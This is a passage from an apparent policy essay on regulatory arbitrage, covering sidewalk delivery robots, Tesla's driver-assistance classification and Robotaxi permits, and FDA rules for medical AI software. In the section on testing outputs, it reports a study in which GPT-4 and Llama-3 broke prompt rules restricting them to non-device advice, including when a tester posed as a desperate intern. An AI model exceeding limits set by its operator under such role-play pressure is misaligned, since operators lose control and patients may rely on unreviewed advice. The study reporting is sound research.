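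San Francisco's permit for sidewalk robots worked almost like a ban, because no delivery business could have operated on its terms. In December 2017 the city limited the robots to testing, with three per company and nine citywide. They could travel at no more than 3 miles an hour, a person had to stay within 30 feet, and companies had to keep them away from busy areas. Postmates still obtained a permit in 2019 for the project that later became Serve. A company might have applied to gain experience near its engineers or to build a good relationship with the city, but would have had little reason to if it wanted only easy rules.

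Starship has concentrated partly on university campuses through a partnership with the delivery platform Grubhub, and it has also operated at Wayne State University in Detroit. Campuses offer a regulatory advantage because they often have one owner, so a company can negotiate with the university instead of a city council. But students also order a lot of food over short distances, and campus paths are wide and have few cars, so the choice of campuses is poor evidence that Starship was steering toward lighter regulation.

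DoorDash's delivery robot, Dot, was operating in Phoenix and the San Francisco area by July 2026. The company chose Salt Lake City as its next test site because of the city's bad weather. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026) reported in November that DoorDash wanted to train Dot to handle rain, sleet and snow and to build a "safety case", a structured argument that the robot is safe. The Utah winter is a sufficient technical reason for the choice, but other snowy cities would also have worked, and state law may have helped DoorDash choose among them.

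### A legal robot with four deliveries

Pennsylvania's law is among the most permissive on weight and speed, but Kiwibot decided against a permanent service because of "infrastructure challenges". The state authorised the company to make deliveries in 2021. Between September and December, its robots served a food truck, a pharmacy and a library in Bloomfield, a Pittsburgh neighbourhood, as part of a $5.25 million programme to help cities prepare for automated vehicles. According to Smart Cities Dive, Kiwibot completed 4 deliveries to customers and 972 simulated ones. Cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees stopped the robots.

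Kiwibot made 12 customer deliveries in its Detroit trial. The first restaurant had trouble training its staff to use the robots, then ran short of workers and went back to its usual system. At the second, few customers used the service, and a city official thought many did not know it existed. The company again turned to simulated trips.

These were small pilots of an early robot, and a newer one might be able to use the same sidewalks. They still show that there can be almost no deliveries even after a state removes the legal obstacles. A researcher who counted only robots and laws might conclude from Bloomfield that permissive rules have no effect, when it was the sidewalks that limited deliveries. A city with smooth sidewalks and many restaurants might attract robots despite strict rules, and the comparison would then understate how much the rules discourage them.

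### Pedestrians, couriers and cities

Disabled people have raised some of the most serious objections. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, described how a Starship robot blocked the kerb ramp she needed while she was still in the road. The university paused the trial. In September 2025 a video of a delivery robot colliding with a man's motorised wheelchair in Los Angeles spread widely. A robot that stops when it is uncertain can trap a person who needs a kerb ramp, even if it is only a minor nuisance to people who can step around it.

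Serve replies that it consults disability rights advocates and that its robots brake automatically, even when a remote supervisor steers them toward an obstacle. It also argues that replacing cars with lighter, slower robots would make streets safer. That may be true for trips otherwise made by car, but replacing a bicycle courier with a robot has a much less clear benefit and moves the risk from the road to the sidewalk.

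DoorDash told Kentucky lawmakers in August 2026 that its autonomous delivery vehicles had travelled about 200,000 miles with no major safety incidents or injuries, according to Kentucky General Assembly minutes. That is encouraging but not yet strong evidence, because the true injury rate could still be as high as one in about 67,000 miles at 95% confidence. At the same meeting, Representative Donworth asked for more liability insurance than the companies had proposed. The Kentucky bill would require $100,000 in coverage, and a serious injury can easily cost more than that.

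Crowding is another complaint. In Chicago, a runner filmed a group of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk in the Lincoln Park neighbourhood, and residents expressed their frustration in CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that sent several robots onto new routes as they left their station, according to ABC13 Houston's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Such complaints matter more under a pilot programme than under a state law with strong preemption. Serve acknowledges that it may need "positive community feedback" to expand in Chicago and Los Angeles, whereas a city would have no such leverage over the company under the Kentucky bill.

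Opponents also fear for couriers' pay and jobs. DoorDash says that Dot will "support human networks and not replace them" by taking short, lower-paid trips that couriers sometimes neglect. This is plausible while robots are few. But Serve tells investors that labour is the largest cost in delivery and that it designs its technology to reduce that cost. It also predicts that cheaper delivery will create local jobs.

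Serve's report also gives a reason to automate that is unrelated to sidewalk law. The "tailwinds" it lists for Serve's business include pressure on delivery companies to treat gig workers as employees and city limits on the fees that delivery platforms charge restaurants. If a platform buys robots because employing couriers has become more expensive, employment law is steering its decision. This is not arbitrage in the strict sense, because delivery by robot is a different activity from delivery by courier. A study of robot statutes alone would miss this motive, even if the motive explained more of the robots' deployment than any weight limit did.

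## Letters and rulings: Tesla's driver-assistance classification

Tesla, the electric car maker, used an existing legal category, while makers of delivery robots asked legislators for a new one. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and turns through city streets while the owner watches. The company told California's DMV that this was driver assistance, which needs no testing permit. Meanwhile its chief executive, Elon Musk, told the public that the cars would soon drive themselves. Records requests have made much of Tesla's correspondence with the DMV public, so outsiders can compare it with the company's public statements.

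### What the SAE levels measure

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation in a standard called J3016. The levels describe how a person and a system divide the work of driving. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some conditions, and the person must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the system needs no one to take over within its set limits. Serve claims this level for its delivery robots, and Ars Technica assigns it to Waymo's driverless taxis. The levels don't measure how well a car drives, so a car that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still at Level 2 if its maker designed it for constant supervision.

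The manufacturer assigns the automation level based on how it designed the feature to work. A regulator can dispute that choice, just as it can dispute the intended use of a medical device.

California's rules on autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. Until the DMV revised them in 2026, the classification made a large difference even when both cars had a person at the wheel:

| | Level 2 feature in a customer's car | Level 4 prototype with a test driver |
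|---|---|---|
| Testing permit | Not needed | Needed |
| Person at the wheel | Any licensed driver | A trained driver whom the maker has certified as competent |
| Crashes | No report under the testing rules | Public report of each crash, even under manual control |
| Driver takes over from the system | No report | Public report of "disengagements" |

The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for a Manufacturer's Testing Permit* allowed the test driver to be an employee, a contractor or another person the manufacturer designated. Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reported that Tesla would have to disclose crashes under manual control if the state decided its cars were autonomous. A passer-by could not tell a test car operating under a permit from a Tesla using driver assistance, since in both the software drives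 and a person watches for mistakes.

### What Tesla told the regulator

Tesla already held a testing permit, so the dispute was about which driving counted as testing. According to *Tesla's FSD development (or lack of) and communications*, a forum timeline of the emails, DMV officials asked in October 2018 why Tesla had not sent a disengagement report, and Tesla needed to add a car to its permit for a self-driving demonstration in April 2019. Tesla apparently accepted that demonstrating the self-driving it eventually aimed for counted as testing an autonomous vehicle, but it did not treat its customer software that way.

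Starting in late 2019, the DMV pressed Tesla for details of its Full Self-Driving software, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Autoblog reported that Tesla described the software as Level 2 in documents from 2019 and 2020. In November 2020, soon after a small group of drivers began testing the feature for city streets, Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather.

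In December, Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, went further, writing that Tesla did not expect changes that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system. The finished city-streets feature would therefore "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature". Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* reproduces the passage. Williams added that Tesla would get any permits it needed before releasing "true autonomous features" at Level 3 or above. Williams was describing the feature's final form as well as its current abilities, and much of the later argument depends on that description.

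On a call on 9 March 2021, DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, about Musk's prediction of full autonomy by the end of the year. The DMV's memo of the call, released with related letters (California DMV, 2021), records Moore's answer as "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality". Moore said that to reach higher levels, the cars would need to go one or two million miles between driver interventions. The pilot's 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees, had by then covered more than 153,000 miles, which would have been far too few to demonstrate that rate even if no driver had ever intervened.

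The DMV's follow-up letter in April noted Tesla's classification and its promise to seek permits at Level 3. The letter appears to record what Tesla had told officials rather than the findings of an independent examination. In January 2022 the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, told state senator Lena Gonzalez that the feature fell "outside the scope" of the autonomous-vehicle rules because it required a human operator, but he promised to revisit the question. Four months later the department would not say when it expected to finish its review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022).

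The review was still open that October, when Tesla demonstrated the software at the DMV's headquarters. Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims* reported that Tesla had objected to the presence of outside advisers who had criticised the company. By then about 160,000 drivers in North America had access to the software, nearly 200 times the number of cars in the March 2021 pilot. The delay favoured Tesla because the programme kept growing under the classification that officials were supposed to be reconsidering.

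### What buyers and investors heard

At an investor event in April 2019, Musk predicted Teslas would be able to operate fully driverless by the end of 2020, according to *Tesla* (2021), an Ars Technica article. In December 2020, the month of Williams's letter, Musk told an audience he was "extremely confident of achieving full autonomy" and releasing it to customers the next year. NBC Bay Area also quoted him telling investors in January 2021 that he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year.

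Buyers paid $10,000 for a package called Full Self-Driving, and Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The website also warned that the features then available needed active supervision and "do not make the vehicle autonomous", as Fortune (2021) reported. A careful reader would have known that the car could not yet drive itself, but the warning did not correct the impression that autonomy was coming soon.

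Electrek defended Tesla against the charge of contradiction, arguing that the city-streets feature was only one part of the package and that Tesla could later add another feature that took over responsibility, once regulators approved. This makes the statements compatible, but it does not explain why Musk gave investors a timetable that Tesla's engineers would not support. Electrek also saw in the letters "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated, which is business as usual". The letters show that Tesla cared how the DMV classified its software, but not that it would have designed the software differently under other rules.

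### A finished assistant or an unfinished driver

In 2016, Smith rejected a similar argument from Uber but thought Tesla's position was less clear, because Tesla's customers used Autopilot mainly to get somewhere. By December 2021, Tesla was calling its product "full self-driving" and releasing test versions to selected customers, and Smith concluded that the testing rules applied to Tesla too.

Smith argues that Tesla's customers were test drivers and that Tesla therefore had to follow California's rules for testing. The software's name describes Tesla's goal, and the word "beta" means that development is unfinished. Musk had written that Tesla could not test every condition internally, "hence public beta". Tesla chose the customers and told them to watch constantly because the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". Under California law, a test driver has the same job, and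 a company can designate people who are not its employees to do it.

Smith also had to address the definition that Uber had relied on, which requires the capability to drive without human control or monitoring. He suggested that a system under development may be capable of driving but not yet of driving safely, which is why it has a human driver. The DMV's memo supports the claim that Tesla was testing. Tesla collected video when the feature failed or a driver deactivated it, and used the footage to improve the software. Moore called these events "disengagements", the DMV's term for what permit holders must report.

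Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, reached a similar result from the SAE standard, J3016. The standard bases a feature's level on the design intent for the finished product. Koopman argues that if Tesla intends the feature to work eventually without a driver, it is a Level 4 feature under test, even if it needs a driver today. He and the lawyer William Widen later examined Tesla's letters and the California rules and concluded that the beta was Level 4.

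Koopman's distinction matters for safety because a company testing a Level 4 prototype relies on a skilled safety driver to catch the system's mistakes, while a company selling a Level 2 feature must make it acceptably safe with ordinary owners, including those who grow complacent. A firm that calls a prototype Level 2 may have neither safeguard, because it puts immature software in the hands of people who aren't trained to supervise it.

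Tesla can reasonably reply that the driver was responsible at every moment and that the software could not handle construction zones or emergency vehicles, so nobody could reasonably call it capable of driving alone. The SAE scale classifies individual features, not a company's ambitions, and Tesla had told the DMV in writing that the finished city-streets feature would remain at Level 2. A later version of J3016 warns against classifying a feature as driver assistance simply because road tests require supervision, but Smith acknowledges that the version California's regulations cited did not contain that warning.

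Tesla's reply is strongest on the text of the rules and on the feature as Williams described it. Smith and Koopman have the better case on the purpose of the rules, which exist because unfinished software can hurt people on public roads. Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who advised the DMV, also thought Tesla had made its "design intent" clear, but his research group had given the department technical advice, not a legal opinion. A maker's intent is also hard to regulate. If hopes of future autonomy were enough to trigger the testing rules, a company that sold simple lane-keeping could need a permit because of its chief executive's speeches, but if the maker's description were enough to settle the question, a developer could avoid the rules by promising that the current version would always need a driver.

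Tesla could hardly have trained and certified 160,000 customers as test drivers, so applying the rules would probably have forced it to limit the beta to employees and contractors, taking the software away from many drivers who wanted it. This gave Tesla a strong incentive to keep the Level 2 label.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that handles vehicle defects, can still investigate Level 2 driver-assistance features. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after connecting 58 incidents to Full Self-Driving. The California classification mainly affected what Tesla had to do before and during testing.

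### The ruling on "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability"

California eventually ruled that Tesla's advertising had exaggerated how autonomous its cars were. The DMV did not decide in that case whether Tesla had tested autonomous vehicles without following the permit rules.

The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and administrative law judge Juliet Cox held a five-day hearing in July 2025. Cox found that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, according to Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the finding that both names were misleading and violated state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

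Cox had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

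The ruling somewhat helps Tesla on the classification. The DMV stated that the advertised cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles at the time and still could not, which is close to what Williams wrote in 2020. The remedy also made the product's name match its lightly regulated category. Tesla ended one-time purchases of the software and now sells it for $99 a month. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) observed that this change distanced the company from its old promise that purchased cars would later drive unsupervised. Future critics will find it harder to use the sales pitch as evidence of design intent.

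Tesla nevertheless sued the DMV on 13 February 2026 to overturn the ruling. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (2026) reports Tesla's arguments that the department never showed that consumers were actually confused and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. Electrek, which is harshly critical of the suit, reported that Tesla's own poll found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names.

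Buyers brought a separate case in federal court. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court found no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling concerns whether buyers can sue together and does not clear the advertising. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

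### Tesla's taxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area

Tesla's ride services come closest to being a case of one firm using one technology under two sets of rules. The company opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in early 2026 it began offering some rides there with no employee in the car. In the Bay Area, Tesla still had a human safety driver in every car in December 2026.

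The permits also differ between California and Texas. 洗车日 (2026) explains in *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*, an article labelled as AI-generated, that Tesla carries Bay Area passengers under a charter-party permit, the kind limousine companies use. Tesla is not on the California Public Utilities Commission's lists of companies allowed to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles. In Texas, driverless taxis need the same state authorisation as driverless trucks.

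The two services diverged further during 2026. Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, to its service in some American cities, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Nobody can supervise a Cybercab as a Level 2 system requires, so Tesla could not describe it as driver assistance. The company had registered 1,107 of them in Texas by late November, though riders had recorded only 518 on the road, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the Robotaxi fleet's unsupervised driving at one million miles.

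Tesla had made little progress toward driverless permits in California. According to CBT News, it had reported only 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016, and none since 2019. California DMV (2026) still listed its permit to test with a driver in October, and Tesla had not applied for anything beyond that. A company must now log 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can apply to test a car without one. Twenty cars that each drove 100 miles a day would finish in 25 days, so the mileage alone is a small obstacle for a company of Tesla's size.

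Reporting requirements are a more plausible deterrent. Tesla would have to count its Bay Area cars as test vehicles and give the DMV data about their performance. The 2026 rules replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and added data on hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Tesla might also fear that if it called the software in its taxis autonomous, officials would ask why similar software in customers' cars was classed as driver assistance. That motive is inferred from Tesla's position, and no released document states it.

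A permit also gives the DMV more control over the business. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars entered construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa (2026), *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The April 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles gave the department the power to impose targeted limits on where and how fast a company's cars drive. Tesla's supervised cars fall outside those rules as long as they count as driver assistance. But a permit can be valuable. Three months before the freeway ban, Waymo won approval to expand to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

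Tesla already runs a driverless service in Austin, so technical inability is a weaker explanation for why its Bay Area cars still have drivers. Lack of demand is also unlikely, since passengers already pay for the supervised rides and removing the driver would save a wage. But software that works in Austin may fail on San Francisco's more difficult streets, and Tesla may have tested more in Austin, where it has its headquarters. The cars, the software versions and the damages that local juries would award after a crash may also differ between the two places.

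Waymo provides a partial check because it operates without drivers in both Austin and the Bay Area. Its success in the Bay Area does not show that Tesla's system is ready for the same streets, because Waymo uses different sensors and has far more driverless experience. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that even in the week of October 2026 when Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

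In August 2026, Nevada's transportation authority approved Tesla's application to run up to 5,000 driverless taxis in and around Las Vegas during the first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla accepted limits on where and how the cars could operate, so it seems willing to face review when approval leads directly to paid driverless rides. California first requires a period of reported testing, a step Tesla has not taken.

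A properly supervised ride is a different service from a driverless one, so keeping a driver in the Bay Area is not in itself arbitrage. Tesla's rides there are better compared with those in a Level 4 prototype that has a test driver. If Tesla uses them to prepare the same software for driverless operation, its employee at the wheel does much the same job as a Waymo test driver. The main difference would be that only Waymo's miles count as tests.

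## Device registers and output tests: medical software

Makers of medical software face a choice much like Tesla's, because US device law exempts some software that advises doctors but generally not software that diagnoses or treats patients by itself. Researchers have two sources of evidence that they lacked for cars: the FDA's public list of the AI devices it has authorised, and each product's output, which anyone with access to the product can compare with its label.

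### Routes to the American market

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. The table lists the five main ways a maker can reach the market, in order of burden.

| Route | What the maker must show first | Standard fee, fiscal 2025 | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Nothing | None | None |
| General wellness product | Nothing, if the product is low-risk and the maker sells it only for a healthy lifestyle | None | None |
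| 510(k) clearance | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale | $24,335 | 90 days |
| De Novo review | That a new type of device, of low or moderate risk, is reasonably safe and effective | $162,235 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | That a high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | $540,783 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel |

Small businesses pay lower fees, and the review-time targets exclude the time a maker spends answering the FDA's questions. Gathering the evidence usually costs far more than the fee, especially if it requires a clinical trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k). None appears to use generative AI.

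The 510(k) route favours firms that follow others. Once the FDA has accepted a new type of device through De Novo review, a rival can seek clearance by citing it as the existing product. A firm that wants light review therefore has reason to make its product resemble one already on sale, or to let a competitor go first.

### Advice that escapes device law

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical advice from the definition of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm commentary, set out the four conditions that the software must meet:

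- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about a patient's care.
- It explains the basis for its recommendations well enough that the professional does not have to rely mainly on them.

The condition on images keeps nearly all radiology software under device law, no matter how carefully a doctor checks the result. The condition on professionals also keeps the replacement version of Calder's dosing software under device law, because it sends doses straight to patients.

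On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical advice and on wellness products. The conditions in the statute did not change, but the agency now reads them more generously and has promised not to enforce the law against some products that do not meet them.

| Subject | Earlier position | Position since 6 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list | A device | Still fails the conditions, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
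| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as one that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and an established blood test |
| Explaining the basis for advice | Detailed disclosure | A summary that suits the user, with the most relevant information first |
| Single measurements, such as vital signs at a check-up | Somewhere between a sample and a pattern | Generally not a pattern, so exempt software may use them |
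| Wearable that estimates blood pressure | A device, according to a warning letter to the maker WHOOP | Possibly a wellness product, if it is non-invasive and the maker makes no medical claims |

Scores that predict heart trouble within the next 24 hours still need review, and so do scores that rely on genetic data with no established relevance. The FDA continues to treat software for time-critical decisions as a device because a doctor in a hurry is less likely to check the reasoning.

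Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment and can withdraw its promise of non-enforcement. They welcome parts of the revision but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

The change on single recommendations probably removes one incentive for arbitrage. Under the earlier guidance, Calder might have escaped review by showing doctors three doses with the best listed first, even if every doctor chose that one. The extra doses would have changed the product's legal class but little else. Calder now has less reason to add them if only one dose makes clinical sense.

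A researcher could also test whether makers respond to the rule by counting how many advisory products gave a single recommendation before January 2026 and how many did so afterwards. The researcher would need product manuals or hospital purchasing records rather than the FDA's list, because a maker that relies on the exemption or on non-enforcement never applies to the agency.

### What the FDA's register contains

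Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* describes the most detailed analysis of the register, in which Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and colleagues examined 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024. These covered 736 distinct devices, because makers often seek a new authorisation for an updated version.

In 85.6% of the devices, or about 630, the AI analyses data. In the rest it helps to generate data, for example by sharpening an image. Among the analysis devices, 65% outline something or take a measurement, such as the volume of an organ. Another 12.9%, about 81 devices, perform triage, flagging an examination so that a clinician looks at it sooner. Devices that detect disease, those that diagnose it and those that do both each make up less than 8%.

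Lotter and colleagues also found that 84.1% of devices assist in patient assessment, such as diagnosis or monitoring, rather than in planning surgery or radiotherapy. This category would also include a device that diagnoses patients alone, so the figure is not the share of devices that leave decisions to a doctor. The analysis does not give the share that act without a clinician. The few well-known examples of such devices mostly examine eyes for diabetic damage.

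A count of authorised devices also leaves out firms that avoided authorisation. Radiology dominates the register partly because makers of radiology devices cannot use the exemption for advice. Only three of the 736 devices work mainly from electronic health records, yet by 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis-warning model from the records company Epic that the FDA had not reviewed. The small number of devices based on health records is consistent with firms steering their products into the exemption, but it would also follow if most such software met the exemption's conditions without any special effort.

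### Triage or diagnosis

Triage software became a legal category in February 2018, when the FDA granted De Novo authorisation to a program from Viz.ai. The program looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. Under the resulting regulation, triage software may notify clinicians about an urgent image, but it may not mark the suspicious spot on the original image or remove any case from the reading queue. A radiologist must still read every scan in the usual way. Diagnostic software, by contrast, may mark the spot and suggest what it is.

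The evidence differs accordingly. Viz.ai tested its algorithm alone on 300 scans, where it caught about 88% of blockages and correctly passed about 90% of scans without one. It also showed that its alert reached a specialist after about 7 minutes on average, compared with 59 for the usual process. Three months later the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on X-rays. Its maker tested the algorithm on 1,000 images and then had 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without it. If every clinician read every case both ways, that study required 9,600 readings.

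The lighter requirement has a sensible basis. If triage software misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan in its normal turn, so the patient should be no worse off than without the software. That reasoning fails if staff take the lack of an alert as a sign that the scan is clear. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to remind doctors that stroke triage software does not provide a diagnosis or replace their own reading of the images. The letter suggests that the agency thought some hospitals were using the software for more than its label allowed.

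The number of triage devices, about 81, could reflect clinical need, since stroke patients lose brain tissue while they wait. It could also reflect payment, since in 2020 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 for each use of Viz.ai's software.

Individual firms provide better evidence of steering than the total. In Australia and Britain, the Australian company Annalise.ai sold chest X-ray software that pointed out more than 100 kinds of finding. Its first American clearances, in 2022, were for triage of a few urgent findings. The company had already built the broader product, so evidence requirements are a more likely explanation for the narrower clearances than technical difficulty, though American radiologists may also have wanted something different.

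Breast screening offers a second clue, because a mammogram is rarely as urgent as a brain scan can be. DeepHealth, which Lotter helped to found, obtained clearance for mammogram triage in 2021 and for a diagnostic product in 2022. A firm that wanted to start earning under lighter requirements would seek clearance in that order. But triage is also useful in screening, because it lets a clinic take more images before a woman leaves, and the diagnostic product may have taken longer to finish.

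Liability does not clearly favour either category, since both kinds of product can produce a flag that a radiologist wrongly ignores. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues gave 652 adults a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% if an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% if participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

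### Testing outputs against the rules

A language model can give general reference information in one answer and a consultant's advice in the next. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 could keep to the rules for exempt advice.

The researchers first told each model to follow instructions based on the FDA's guidance. They then presented scenarios involving preventive care and time-critical emergencies. Every answer about preventive care followed these instructions. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific direction that would make software a medical device.

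A longer prompt with examples of permitted and forbidden advice did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers also posed as a desperate intern who needed help with a patient, and both models again gave device-like advice.

Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The test also covered few scenarios, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. The emergency answers would still count as device functions under the January 2026 guidance, because the FDA still treats time-critical advice that way.

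Breaking the rule was not necessarily bad for the patient. Some of the advice was suitable for a bystander, and a model that refused to give advice in an emergency could cause more harm than one that answered. The legal line is based on the risk of relying on software when time is short, but urgency also makes an answer valuable.

The result weakens the case for relying on disclaimers. If detailed instructions in the prompt cannot keep a model within its category, an on-screen notice will do even less, because it does not affect the model's output. A notice may still change how much a user trusts the answer. But the FDA judges intended use by more than the label, so a maker that knows its product regularly gives device-like advice cannot safely rely on a notice alone.

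The experiment shows a gap between label and function but doesn't establish why the gap exists. OpenAI and Meta built general-purpose models, and the researchers supplied the medical setting and the legal restriction. Evidence of steering would have to come from a company that sold such a tool to doctors. It would be strong evidence if the company found device-like answers in an internal test and then decided to keep the adviser label.

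Some firms sell medical chatbots with little apparent concern for the rules. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) lists 16 health products based on language models, 11 of them for the general public. None was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. The list is a selection, and some of the products may not have needed approval.

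Freyer and colleagues' main example was Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million downloads. When first opened, the app displayed a warning that it was no substitute for professional advice, then offered an "AI Doctor" that suggested diagnoses and treatments. When a tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and missed the possibility of a blood clot in the lung. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app's medical purpose made it a medical device despite the warning. The case is therefore closer to evasion than to arbitrage, because the app was already breaking the law.

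### Wellness and companion chatbots

Whether an app counts as a wellness product depends heavily on what its maker claims. An app that helps people relax or manage stress can be a wellness product, while one that offers to treat depression is a device, even if the two hold much the same conversations. Neither of the FDA's January 2026 documents mentions artificial intelligence, according to Gonzalez and Newberger, so they do not settle when a chatbot becomes a device.

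Earkick has switched between medical and non-medical descriptions of its mental-health chatbot. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted such language because users did. Its website called the chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor". The company later dropped the medical terms and described a "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive maintained that the app did not diagnose anyone. If the chatbot worked the same way throughout, the company clearly changed the description without changing the task, though the AP report does not establish that the law caused each change.

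State laws had recently made such words riskier. In June 2025 Nevada barred companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. In August Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. In response, the makers of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support, blocked users in Illinois. They complained that the law banned apps like theirs but not general-purpose chatbots. Giving up those customers is stronger evidence than a new slogan that a rule affected behaviour.

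Makers of products labelled as companions, unlike makers of wellness products, claim no health benefit at all. Users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with fictional characters, created characters that presented themselves as psychologists. The company told users to treat what the characters said as fiction. Companionship and entertainment are large markets in their own right, so the companion label is poor evidence that Character.AI was avoiding medical rules. But distressed users can still end up talking to a supposed psychologist that no health regulator has examined.

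Woebot's maker sought FDA authorisation for a chatbot to treat postpartum depression and in 2021 won "breakthrough" status, which gives a firm closer contact with reviewers. In June 2025 the company closed its consumer app. Its founder, Alison Darcy, partly blamed the cost and difficulty of obtaining authorisation, and said the FDA had not worked out how to regulate language models. The closure gave other founders good reason to take note, though one case does not prove that review is unworkable.

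The FDA's position remains unsettled. Its digital health advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that in March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to RecovryAI's chatbot for patients, which suggests that some firms still think review is worth seeking. In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press).

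### Firms that asked for review

IDx-DR is the best-known counterexample to the idea that makers keep a doctor in the loop to avoid the FDA. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The primary care clinic receives a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to retest in a year, and no specialist looks at the photographs first.

IDx, the company behind the system, ran a trial at ten primary care sites with 900 diabetic patients who had no history of the disease. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training. Specialists at an independent centre judged the patients' eyes from more detailed images, without knowing the system's results. IDx had agreed in advance that the system should beat 85% sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, and 82.5% specificity, the share of other patients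 it correctly clears.

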